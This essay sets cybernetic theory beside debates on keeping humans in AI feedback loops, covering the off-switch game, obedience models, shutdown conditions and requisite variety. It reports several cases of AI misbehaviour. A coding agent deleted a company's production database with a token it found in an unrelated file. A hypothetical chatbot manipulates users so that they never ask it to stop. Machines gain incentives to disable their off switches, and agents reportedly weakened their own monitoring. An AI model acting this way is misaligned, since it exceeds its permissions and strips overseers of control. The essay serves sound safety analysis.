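# Keeping humans in the feedback loops of AI systems: the cybernetic case and the case for full autonomy

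## Feedback loops and where a person can stand in them

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system acts, senses the result and uses it to choose the next action. Examples include a thermostat, a person reaching for a cup, and an AI system that edits a database and reads the error messages. Cybernetics, the study of such systems, bears on a practical dispute over whether engineers should build AI systems so that human judgement stays inside the loop, or whether people are too slow and error-prone to belong there.

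### The parts of a loop

A thermostat controls temperature through a feedback loop. The owner sets a target of 20 °C, called the reference. A thermometer, the sensor, measures 17 °C. The thermostat compares the two numbers, finds an error of three degrees and switches on the boiler. The room warms, and when the reading reaches 20 °C, the thermostat switches the boiler off. Then someone opens a window in January. Control engineers call this a disturbance, meaning anything that pushes the outcome away from the reference. The thermostat can correct for it without any information about windows, because the room cools, the error returns and the boiler starts again.

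Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, give the general form:

u(t) = K(r(t) − y(t))

Here r is the reference, y the measured output and u the corrective action, all at time t. K is the gain, which sets how strongly the system responds to an error. If K is one kilowatt per degree, an error of three degrees produces three kilowatts of heat. An ordinary household thermostat only switches between full heat and none. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the error, whereas positive feedback enlarges it.

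A heater on a timer has no such cycle. It runs from six to eight in the morning whatever the temperature, so the house stays cold when the window is open and overheats on a mild day. This is open-loop operation, in which the action does not depend on the result. The thermostat runs in a closed loop. Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, illustrated the difference with a lift. The outer door should open only when the lift is at that floor. If it opened because the lift had been ordered there, a passenger might step into the shaft. Wiener defined feedback as control of a machine "on the basis of its actual performance rather than its ...".

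However, feedback can make a system unstable and can carry the sensor's errors into its behaviour, according to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to a control-engineering textbook. A ship's steering gear that corrects too sharply or too late swings the rudder past its mark, then further past it on the other side, until the mechanism fails. Any link that engineers add to a loop, including a person, can cause this kind of trouble.

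### Cybernetics, and how AI went its own way

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the subject during the Second World War, when he and Julian Bigelow worked on apparatus to predict where an aircraft would be when an anti-aircraft shell arrived. In most fire-control systems of the time, a person still pointed the gun. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener described this gun-pointer as "coupled into" the system and an essential part of it, so that designers had to know how people point guns before they could get the mathematics of the machine right. An AI system can likewise be called coupled if its behaviour continues to depend on human judgement while it operates or learns, and decoupled if it acts and corrects itself without human judgement affecting the outcome in time.

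The two men and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth found the same pattern in the body. When some patients with an injured cerebellum reach for a cigarette, their hand swings past it and then back past it again, much like the badly adjusted rudder. In 1947 the group named its field, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, after the Greek word for steersman.

Wiener distinguished feedback loops that include a person from those that do not. His example of a loop without a person was the thermostat, and his example of a loop with one was a railway signalman, who pulls levers to set switches and signals. Because a switch may have frozen or snow may have bent a signal arm, each device sends its actual state back to the tower, and the signalman must act on that information. The levers also interlock, which prevents some of the more disastrous combinations. Machines therefore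 supply the information on which the signalman bases his judgement, and they limit what he can do. The same is true for anyone who supervises an AI system today.

Artificial intelligence began as a separate programme a few years later. John McCarthy, then at Dartmouth College, introduced the term in a 1955 proposal for a project held the following summer. He later said that one reason for the new name was to escape the association with cybernetics. *Conjoined Twins*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, traces how the field's leaders then defined it in ways that excluded much of cybernetics. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, for instance, wrote a program that treated logical deduction as a search through possible steps. Such a program uses hardly any feedback from the outside world. Neural networks, on which most current AI is based, came from the cybernetic side of the split.

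Feedback loops are central again with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without instructions for each step. Wang and colleagues describe agents in the terms of cybernetics: the text that the model has accumulated so far is the state of the system, the language model is the regulator, and the results that tools return are the feedback. They argue for this framework without testing it, but it fits the way agents run. It also helps to show a weakness in agents. Feedback arrives as text, such as an error message, and a language model may repeat its earlier plan as if it had never received the message. The loop is then open in practice, even though the engineer designed it to be closed.

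### One database change, four places for a person

Suppose a company asks an agent to split a column of customers' full names into two. The agent reads the table's structure, writes a command and runs it on a copy. The command returns an error because some names have three parts. The agent revises the command, runs it on the live database and checks the result. The instruction is the reference, the error messages and checks are the sensors, and the three-part names are a disturbance.

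When a person is *in the loop*, the agent pauses the live run and shows a permission prompt, a request that the person approve this one action before it runs. The agent does not change the database unless the person approves.

A person *on the loop* watches the log while the agent works and can halt the agent or reverse its change, but the change still goes through if the person is away.

A person *over the loop* decides beforehand which databases the agent may access, forbids deletions, restricts the agent's credentials to match, and reads a summary on Friday. They never see individual commands.

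*Outside the loop*, nobody's judgement reaches the change in time. The company may hear about a mistake from its customers.

A real case shows how quickly the last position can come about. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies, together with its backups. Aquino (2026) recounts the sequence in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. The agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate area for tests. When it encountered a mismatch in its login credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in a file unrelated to the task. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. Thirty hours later the founder,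 Jeremy Crane, was still working to restore service. Somebody on the loop would have had those nine seconds to notice and react. A compulsory prompt before any deletion would have given a person more time to intervene, if they read it before answering.

The terms "in," "on" and "out of" the loop come largely from the debate on weapons. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into those that can use force only on a human command (in the loop), under an operator who can override them (on the loop) or without any human input (out of the loop). In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) still defines the terms in nearly the same way for military AI, but acknowledges that the image of a loop is a simplification. Neither classification has a category for a person who only sets limits in advance.

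### Gates and switches

Outside the military, usage is looser still. Computer scientists use "human in the loop" both for an annotator who repeatedly labels difficult examples sent by a learning system and for a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose replacing the spatial picture with a causal question: what happens if the person contributes nothing?

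A person's role is constitutive if the process produces no output unless they act. Baum and Laux call this a human in the loop and compare the role to a gate. The role is corrective if the process produces its output without the person acting, but they could have prevented, modified or overridden it. Baum and Laux call this a human on the loop and compare the role to a switch.

Whether a person is a gate or a switch depends on what happens if they do nothing, not on how closely they pay attention. A clerk whose signature the process requires is a gate, even if the clerk signs without reading. An administrator who reads every line of the log and leaves everything alone is a switch. The administrator's vigilance is still valuable, since they would have intervened if a change had been faulty, but it did not cause the change. Older scales of automation miss this distinction because they rank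 systems by degrees of machine authority. They put a computer that acts once a person approves just one level below a computer that allows a limited time for a veto. In the database example, both designs might show the administrator the same window with the same two buttons, but if the administrator does not respond, the change proceeds only in the second design.

Corrective oversight also differs in its timing, and here Baum and Laux distinguish three modes:

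- Synchronous: a person monitors the system as it runs and can intervene before the particular output takes effect.
- Asynchronous: a person reviews logs or audits at intervals. The intervention changes what the system does in future and comes too late for the decision under review.
- Anticipatory: a person sets constraints and limits of authority before the system runs, and revises them in the light of how it behaves.

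Oversight is synchronous if changes wait for a person's review, however long that takes. This includes the case where the company collects a day's worth of changes and releases them only after an evening review. Anticipatory oversight is a form of feedback because people can later revise the limits they set; a limit that nobody can revisit counts as ordinary design. A person over the loop typically combines anticipatory and asynchronous oversight.

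Baum and Laux suggest that anticipatory oversight may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast, too opaquely or on too large a scale for anyone to react. This is plausible, but so far only a proposal. The PocketOS deletion shows how it can fail. Confining the agent's task to a staging area did not prevent the deletion, because the agent could still reach a usable token.

One person can occupy several of these roles at once. In a self-driving car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, the driver is constitutive for lane changes. If the car also chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, the driver is a synchronous corrector of the routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, but if the driver can adjust its sensitivity beforehand, that is anticipatory oversight. Saying that this car has a human in the loop would therefore be accurate for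 lane changes but misleading for emergency braking.

None of these positions guarantees that the person does any good. Baum and Laux therefore call someone a human overseer only if that person is systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. The clerk who signs forms without reading them does not qualify. Separately from the person's causal role, Baum and Laux ask whether the person forms a judgement independently of the machine or through it. A judge may weigh a computed risk score against other knowledge of the case. A clinician who has worked for years with an alarm system in intensive care may have come to see danger the way the system's model represents it, even when overruling an alarm. The second arrangement can work well, but it makes the clinician a less independent check.

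### Coupled at one level, decoupled at another

Whether a system is coupled depends on which of its decisions one looks at, and also on the level of organisation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient (real-time oversight). A developer tracks the system's accuracy over many patients and eventually retrains it (systemic oversight). A compliance officer, drawing on patient reports, can order that retraining (compliance oversight). If the hospital removed the radiologist's check and kept the other two layers, the system would be decoupled for each scan but still coupled over the months in which people review it.

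Training on human feedback couples most of today's language models to people in a similarly slow way. Developers show people pairs of answers from a model and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Human judgement is the sensor in this loop, supplying the measure of error that developers use to correct the model.

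This loop corrects a model's tendencies. People's ratings can make a later version less inclined to delete a storage volume on its own initiative, but they cannot restore a volume that has already been deleted. The raters also usually have no connection to the company whose database is at stake and know nothing about its backups or customers. An agent may therefore have been shaped by a great deal of human judgement and still run each command with nobody watching.

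The British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described systems with two nested feedback loops. As Wang and colleagues summarize it, a fast inner loop keeps the system within its bounds, and a slow outer loop changes those bounds when the system keeps breaching them. Much of the disagreement about human oversight is about what each loop should handle. Few people would want to approve an agent's every keystroke, but few would give up all influence over its goals, particularly after Wiener's 1960 warning about machines whose purposes people cannot correct in time.

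The term "fully autonomous" needs the same care. Human Rights Watch applied it both to weapons with no human involvement and to weapons with a person on the loop whose supervision is too limited to count. Human Rights Watch (2013) observed that the US military's directive uses "autonomous weapon system" more broadly, to include human-supervised weapons. For AI systems in general, a workable definition is that a system is fully autonomous in a task if it is decoupled throughout that task, meaning that it needs no one's approval and no one can change the outcome in time. A model trained on human feedback can meet this definition, and so can an agent whose supervisor has nine seconds to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

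An AI system can still have a check on its actions after the person is removed. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) describes a design for database changes in which one AI role drafts a change and rehearses it on a copy, another reviews the request along with measurements from the copy, and a deterministic program applies what the reviewer approves. In the company's benchmark, leading AI models acting alone broke live database clusters 13 times. The design blocked 12 of those 13 harms and approved 99.7% of the safe changes. PostgresAI sells database tools and was testing its own architecture, so outsiders should repeat the test before anyone relies on the figures. Even so, the results give a baseline for judging human approval. To improve on it, a person at the approval step has to catch what the automated reviewer lets through or contribute something it lacks, such as knowing what the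 company wanted from the change. Which human contributions improve outcomes in this way, and how much time, attention and skill do they require?

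## Correcting a machine's goal while it acts

A person can correct a feedback loop's reference, the value the loop tries to maintain. If the sensor and boiler work, a thermostat set to 30 °C by mistake will hold the room at 30 °C and register no error. Only the occupants can tell that the setting is wrong, and they have to notice the heat and turn the dial. Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that such corrections may come too late when machines are fast and able to learn.

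### The argument of 1960

The article appeared in Science and began as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. Its central argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People state their purposes incompletely.
2. Machines can act faster than people come to understand what the machines are doing.
3. Some actions are irreversible.
4. Therefore, either people can intervene while the machine is running, or the purpose must be right from the start.

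Wiener drew on folk tales and ghost stories to support the first premise. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. The talisman grants the wish literally: an official from the factory where the man's son works soon brings him £200 as consolation because the machinery has killed his son. Wiener expected the same trouble from a machine that learned military strategy by playing war games. If the game's rules for victory differ from the country's actual goals, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country.

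The second premise is modest, since Wiener allowed that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they build. But if understanding takes longer than the operation, their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant", as when a driver sees a wall but brakes too late. Machines that learn are harder to understand. By 1960, a checkers (draughts) program could beat its designer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and the designer could no longer follow many of the steps that led to its moves.

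The conclusion is that people must either be able to interfere once the machine has started or make certain beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". Since the first premise makes such certainty rare, the argument favours keeping intervention possible. But someone who thinks that engineers can specify or teach goals well enough could accept all three premises and still build a fully autonomous system. The argument also has little force for actions that people can easily reverse. If a company can restore a database from a backup in a minute, it can still correct a mistake after the machine has acted.

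To intervene while a machine acts, a supervisor needs timely information about it as well as a working stop button. Wiener compared the lack of such information to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but sensation fails. The patient cannot stand up because the muscles and tendons send no signals about the body's position. Wiener considered this loss of sensation as much of a deprivation as paralysis.

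In Norbert Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and it makes bottles that nobody buys. By the time the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier, the unsold stock has caused bankruptcy. The owner could have halted the machines on any day of those six months. The feedback loop has two faults. Its reference, or target, counts bottles made and ignores bottles sold, and its sensor is slow, so news of the glut reaches the owner late. Repairing either fault might have saved the business. A better target would have slowed production automatically, and with a weekly stock report the owner would have known to slow it by hand.

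### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned from its own play, published a refutation in Science that September. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He argued that, apart from an occasional malfunction, only what people put into a machine comes out of it. Its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by the programmer's rules. Samuel wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

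Wiener had already answered part of this. His article opens by rejecting the idea that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and the inference that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His evidence was the checkers program, which could beat its author even though he had supplied all its rules for learning.

The definition of learning that Wiener gave a few years later in *God and Golem, Inc.* makes the two positions easier to reconcile. A system turns incoming messages into outgoing ones, and it learns if it adjusts its method to do better by some criterion of merit. The programmer supplies the criterion, and the new strategies follow from it. Samuel could therefore say that a surprising strategy came from the programmer, and Wiener could say that the programmer had not foreseen it.

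The argument also doesn't require machines to have a will. The bottle factory has no will and does exactly what its owner told it to do. Samuel's own phrase about subsidiary intentions describes how a harmless goal can lead to harmful means. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so as a step toward resolving a mismatch in its credentials. Samuel's refutation is stronger on responsibility, because if a machine's purposes come from people, the mistakes in those purposes do too.

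In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and his view had not changed nearly twenty years later. In comments written for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote that the late Wiener had "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears were "largely unjustified". He thought people who followed Wiener on this were blaming the computer for human failings.

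Samuel preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the only danger in machines was "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and he thought it still valid in 1981. But a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible embodies such a shortcoming, so the two men disagreed less about the source of the danger than about its size. The record up to 1981 did little to settle that disagreement, because few machines yet combined speed, learning and irreversible action in the way that worried Wiener. Samuel himself noted that computers had so far served mainly to store and process information and that the automatic factory was "still not fully realized".

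### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, later used Wiener's observations to question the fundamental assumptions of AI research, according to *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), an article about AI in education. One such assumption is that designers give the machine an objective and the machine takes it as given. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, studies what happens to human control if designers drop that assumption.

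They started from the problem that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even if nobody has given it an instinct for self-preservation. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Avoiding shutdown is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, since the programmer asked only for coffee.

In the game, the machine's aim is to do what is valuable for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person is U, and it has three options:

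- It can act at once and bypass the person, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Suppose the database agent, having split the customers' names into two columns, now proposes to delete the old column. If nothing else uses that column, the deletion is worth +10 to the company. If the invoicing software still reads it, the deletion is worth −10. The agent gives the good case a probability of 0.6 and the bad case 0.4. Acting at once is then worth

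0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

An administrator who knows about the invoicing software and always decides correctly will approve the deletion in the good case and stop it in the bad one. Waiting for this administrator is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring gains 4, which is the expected harm that the administrator's refusals prevent.

The same holds for any action and any probabilities. A perfect judge turns U into max(U, 0), the larger of U and zero. In every possible case this is at least as large as U, and it is also at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least as large as the average of U and at least as large as 0:

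E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The left side is the value of deferring to a perfect judge, and the right side is the value of the machine's best choice on its own. If the machine gives some probability both to U being positive and to U being negative, the left side is strictly larger. So even a machine that is 99% confident does better by waiting, provided that waiting is free and the judge is perfect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this matches a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

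The benefit depends on the link between the person's choice and the value of the action. A lightning strike that switched the machine off would carry no information about U. If the administrator in the example approved changes at random, half the time, waiting would be worth half of 2, or 1, and the agent would do better to act without waiting.

### A judge who makes mistakes and takes time

No administrator is always right. Let e be the probability that the administrator makes the wrong decision, whichever case applies. In the good case the administrator approves with probability 1 − e, and in the bad case with probability e. Deferring is now worth

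6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e

The value of deferring is 5 if the error rate e is 10%, and 3 if it is 30%. At 40% the value falls to 2, the same as acting alone, so deferring is better than acting alone only if e is below 0.4.

A single error rate doesn't distinguish blocking a good change from approving a bad one. If the administrator blocks a share f of good changes and approves a share m of bad ones, deferring is worth 6(1 − f) − 4m. An administrator who approves everything without reading it has f = 0 and m = 1, so deferring is worth 2, the same as the agent acting alone. Finding out how often real reviewers make each kind of mistake requires experiments.

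Asking also takes the administrator's time and delays the action, which the original game leaves out. If these losses total c per request, deferring is better when 6 − 10e − c is greater than 2, which means that e must be below 0.4 − c/10. If c is 1, the administrator must err less than 30% of the time. If c is 4, even a perfect administrator is not worth consulting.

The more reliable the agent's proposals, the better the person has to be. With stakes of +10 and −10, the thresholds are as follows:

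| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate must be below, if asking is free | Error rate must be below, if asking costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 | no judge is good enough |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 | no judge is good enough |

If asking a person about an agent's proposals has no drawbacks, it helps only when the person errs less often than the proposals turn out badly. The simplest case for autonomy is that fewer people meet that standard as agents improve, and the drawbacks of asking eventually outweigh any improvement a person could make.

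In the table, however, a bad action loses only as much as a good one gains. Suppose a deletion is again worth +10 in the good case, with a probability of 0.99, but destroys records worth 500 in the bad case. Acting is worth 9.9 − 5 = 4.9. Deferring is worth 9.9 − 14.9e, which is higher as long as e is below about 0.34. So the same agent, equally confident, should now wait for a person who is wrong a third of the time, whereas before it should have waited only for someone wrong no more than 1% of the time. Wiener's third premise matters here because an irreversible action usually has a larger possible loss than one that somebody can undo.

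A company can use this arithmetic whether or not its agent does. It can estimate the probabilities, losses, error rates and costs for each kind of command, and require a permission prompt only where the expected benefit exceeds the cost. A prompt would often be justified before deleting the only copy of a table, but rarely before reading from one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated human error differently, by letting it depend on the stakes. In their model the probability that the person approves an action of value U is

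1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how erratic the person is. At β = 0 the person never errs, and as β grows without limit the choice becomes a coin toss. With β = 5, the person gets an action worth +10 or −10 wrong about 12% of the time, and one worth +1 or −1 about 45% of the time. In the example, deferring to this person would be worth 4.8.

If the machine's beliefs about U also follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring has a compact form:

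gain = σ² × (responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability of being overruled)

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with the value of the action. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with the quality of the person's judgement. The second is the machine's expected loss if the person overruled its best guess for no reason. The machine does better by deferring when the first term is larger.

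Both assumptions are convenient, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls them "typically not realistic". It finds that five statistics are enough to determine the machine's choice, whatever its beliefs and whatever the pattern of human error. The basic trade-off therefore still holds without the bell curve. The assumption that people err mainly when little is at stake is especially doubtful for software agents, because a command that wipes a database can be as short and unremarkable as one that tidies it.

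People may also lack information that the machine has. Suppose the agent has tested the deletion on a copy and now considers it 95% safe, so that acting is worth 9. The administrator sees only the command, judges it more likely to do harm than good, and refuses. The refusal is reasonable given what the administrator knows, but it makes deferring worth 0. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players who see only part of the situation. In the database case, the obvious remedy is to show the administrator the test results, but the administrator must be able to trust them.

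### Uncertainty that wears off

A machine's incentive to defer depends on its uncertainty about what the person values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the machine is certain of those values, deferring is optimal only when the person never errs. Any chance of a mistaken veto then gives the machine a reason to disable its off switch. That is sometimes the right design, as in their example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the child's judgement is poor, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. But a machine with a wrong goal and unwarranted certainty would also deny competent adults the switch.

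Designers cannot fix this by making the machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who overstates the machine's uncertainty about a customer's preferences. The machine became more likely to wait, but past a certain point it also became less useful, because it could no longer identify which action was worth proposing. It produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from, which suggests the problem could be worse for agents with many tools.

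Even well-judged uncertainty may not last. In the game, the person's decision is the only source of information about U. A machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. The more it learns, the less it can learn from the person's veto. This is harmless if the machine has learned the right goal, but if its starting assumptions excluded the truth, it will become confident in a mistaken goal and discount the people who object.

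How far the theorem applies to today's language models is also an open question. The theorem concerns a machine that evaluates its actions using an explicit, uncertain estimate of human value. Developers train language models partly on human ratings, which does not guarantee that a model's uncertainty about its user's wishes is accurate or governs what the model does.

### Obedience and missing information

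A simpler design would have the machine follow every order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the drawbacks of this design. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take some action, and the robot decides whether to comply. They share a reward, but only the person knows the preferences that determine it. The robot has to infer those preferences from the orders, which are sometimes mistaken.

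Blind obedience is the best policy only if the person never gives a wrong order. Otherwise, a robot that correctly infers the person's preferences can do better, but only by sometimes disobeying. In the simulations, the robot complied less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. With a more erratic person, the robot learned more slowly because the orders were a noisier guide, but it eventually gained more. Wiener had made a similar point about slavery: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

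This supports autonomy, but it assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. A robot whose model lacks a relevant feature disobeys too often, and may do worse than one that just follows orders. Adding irrelevant features does much less harm. The robot obeys more than it needs to, but it still learns the right preferences in the end.

In an example adapted from the proofs, the bottle factory's controller can run the line at full speed, at half speed or not at all. Its model scores these options on output and energy use, each in proportion to speed. The owner orders half speed because the warehouse is filling up, but the model does not include the warehouse. Whatever weights it gives to output and energy, half speed never scores higher than both full speed and stopping. No preferences in the model would explain the order, so the controller does not carry it out.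 The controller may be quite unsure about the weights, but that uncertainty does not lead it to follow the order, because none of the possibilities it considers involve the warehouse.

This is the hardest case for the off-switch game, because the machine's purpose is incomplete in Wiener's sense and the machine cannot detect what is missing. Milli and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a robot that obeys its first ten orders whatever they are. It also checks how often its own method, given each of those orders alone, would have led it to comply. If the rate is clearly below 100%, its model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than the unmodified one when features were missing from the model, and no worse when none were.

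Milli and colleagues also found a reason to prefer a method that is not optimal in theory. A robot that adopts whichever preferences make the orders so far most probable will follow a first order if any preferences in its model could justify it, and it will act the same way even if it misjudges how erratic the person is. The theoretically optimal robot is not guaranteed to do either. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. The simulations used artificial people with a simple pattern of error, in tasks where one step did not affect the next, so the size of these effects in practice is unknown. The advice is better supported than the numbers, because any model of what people want will probably leave something out.

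### Keeping the switch connected

In the off-switch game, a machine that waits for a decision will also carry it out. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) distinguishes the person's request that the machine shut down, the machine's response, and whether the system stops. Its example is a highly capable chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. The chatbot could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop. It could also close when told to, and then open a new chat window.

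They identify three conditions that together guarantee that the system does the user no harm on average:

- Obedience: if the person requests shutdown, the system shuts down.
- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the system continue is worse than stopping it.
- Caution: stopping the system would do no harm on average, measured against a neutral baseline.

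When continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the system to stop, and an obedient system does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution ensures that always stopping does no harm.

Without caution, a system can obey every request and still escape control by making itself indispensable, so that a sensible person would not switch it off. For example, suddenly stopping an agent that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. Shutdown may also fail because the system has passed its work to other agents that keep running. According to Carey and Everitt, a proper shutdown should end the system's influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user.

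An older approach, utility indifference, is meant to protect the off switch without relying on uncertainty. Designers give the machine a compensating reward when someone tells it to shut down, tuned so that it gains nothing by seeking or avoiding the order. But such a machine also has no reason to maintain equipment it needs only for shutting down, or to avoid creating helpers that ignore the order. A later variant, causal indifference, makes the machine prepare for shutdown without trying to influence whether the order comes. Carey and Everitt show that this solves the problem with helpers but does not ensure that the machine keeps the person properly informed.

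That last gap resembles the loss of feedback in ataxia. People can be vigilant only about what they can observe, so monitoring needs as much protection as the switch. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

Carey and Everitt also consider a system that needs no instructions because it works out when it should stop. They call this shutdown alignment. It corresponds to the second of Wiener's two alternatives, getting the purpose right from the start, and people don't have to supervise the system constantly. Such a system can produce good results while leaving nobody in control. A chatbot, for example, might manipulate a user into revealing what they really want, then do that while ignoring what they say. It would fail a user who really wanted it simply to do as told.

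Under some conditions the two routes converge. Suppose the system is cautious, does not always shut down, can reliably bring about its own shutdown, and can never rule out that a person who requests shutdown, or who is not vigilant, would be better off if it stopped. Then the only way for it to stop whenever it should is to keep the person vigilant and follow the instruction. This result also depends on uncertainty about human values, because a system that knew those values perfectly would not need the instruction.

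Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that imposes obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints. They acknowledge that its main difficulty is that vigilance and caution both refer to what is truly good for the person. A designer who could write that down could build a machine to pursue it directly, and would have much less need for an off switch. In practice, designers have to approximate, and can train agents to explain the consequences of their plans, have AI advisers argue over a plan's merits, or penalise actions with large or irreversible effects. The formal guarantee requires the person to be vigilant with probability one, so a single lapse voids it.

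## How much a human overseer can regulate

A person who notices every reason to stop a machine may still have too few ways to respond. For example, someone who can only approve or refuse an agent's commands cannot repair a damaged database table. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) derived a limit on any regulator, whether a thermostat, a nervous system or a human supervisor. He called it the law of requisite variety, where variety is the number of distinguishable states or actions. The law supports a narrower conclusion than some writers on AI now draw when they treat it as proof that people cannot oversee agents without help.

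### Ashby's table

Ashby presented the law as a game played on a table of letters. D, the source of disturbances, picks a row. The regulator R sees the choice and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can produce the outcome a by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. It can force b or c just as reliably.

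The law depends on no letter appearing twice in the same column of this table. If R gives the same response to two disturbances, the outcomes will therefore differ. If the table gains a fourth row, R has already used every column once to obtain a, and no column can contain a second a, so the fourth disturbance must lead to some other outcome. Three responses can hold three disturbances to a single outcome, but six disturbances will produce at least two outcomes and nine at least three. With r disturbances and c responses, there are at least r/c different outcomes.

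This formula gives a minimum, which R may not be able to reach in a particular table. In Ashby's example with nine rows and three columns, the minimum is three outcomes, but the letters are arranged so that R can do no better than five.

It is convenient to measure variety in bits, where n bits distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. The division then becomes a subtraction:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

E stands for the outcomes that matter, such as the temperature of a room or the condition of a database.

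Not every disturbance needs a response. Ashby contrasted a tortoise, whose shell absorbs bites and blows of many kinds, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to see each thrust coming and parry it. Passive protection of the first sort is called buffering. In the table, it allows a letter to appear more than once in a column, so that one response deals with several disturbances. If each letter can appear up to k times, and K is the logarithm of k, the law becomes:

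V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Suppose a company's agents can fail in 16 equally likely ways, and the person overseeing them has four responses: retry the command, roll back the change, revoke the agent's credentials or call an engineer. The variety of the failures, V(D), is 4 bits and the variety of the responses, V(R), is 2 bits, so the variety of the outcomes is at least 4 − 2 = 2 bits, or four different outcomes. The company wants only one outcome, in which the data is intact and the task is finished. That outcome can appear only once in each response's column, so each response can fix at most one failure, and the overseer can fix at most four of the 16.

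The company then adds safeguards that absorb the differences between paired failures, so that one response works for both failures in a pair. This buffering lowers the minimum by 1 bit, to 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 bit, or two outcomes, and the overseer can now correct up to eight failures. To deal with all 16, the overseer would need eight different responses, or 16 without the buffering.

### The overseer as a channel

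In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, reprinted in 1991, Ashby explained that he had found the law before realising it was related to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon considered a message that picks up noise in transit and a second channel that carries corrections. The capacity of the correction channel limits how much noise the receiver can remove. In Ashby's version, the disturbances are the noise, the regulator is the correction channel, and the message is that nothing should change. A regulator therefore cannot remove more variety than it can take in and pass on as information.

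An exercise in Ashby's book shows how to measure how much a regulator can do. A ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which together come to about 6.3 bits per second. Since ships normally steer safely by these means, the gusts, traffic and shoals they meet cannot normally require more than that.

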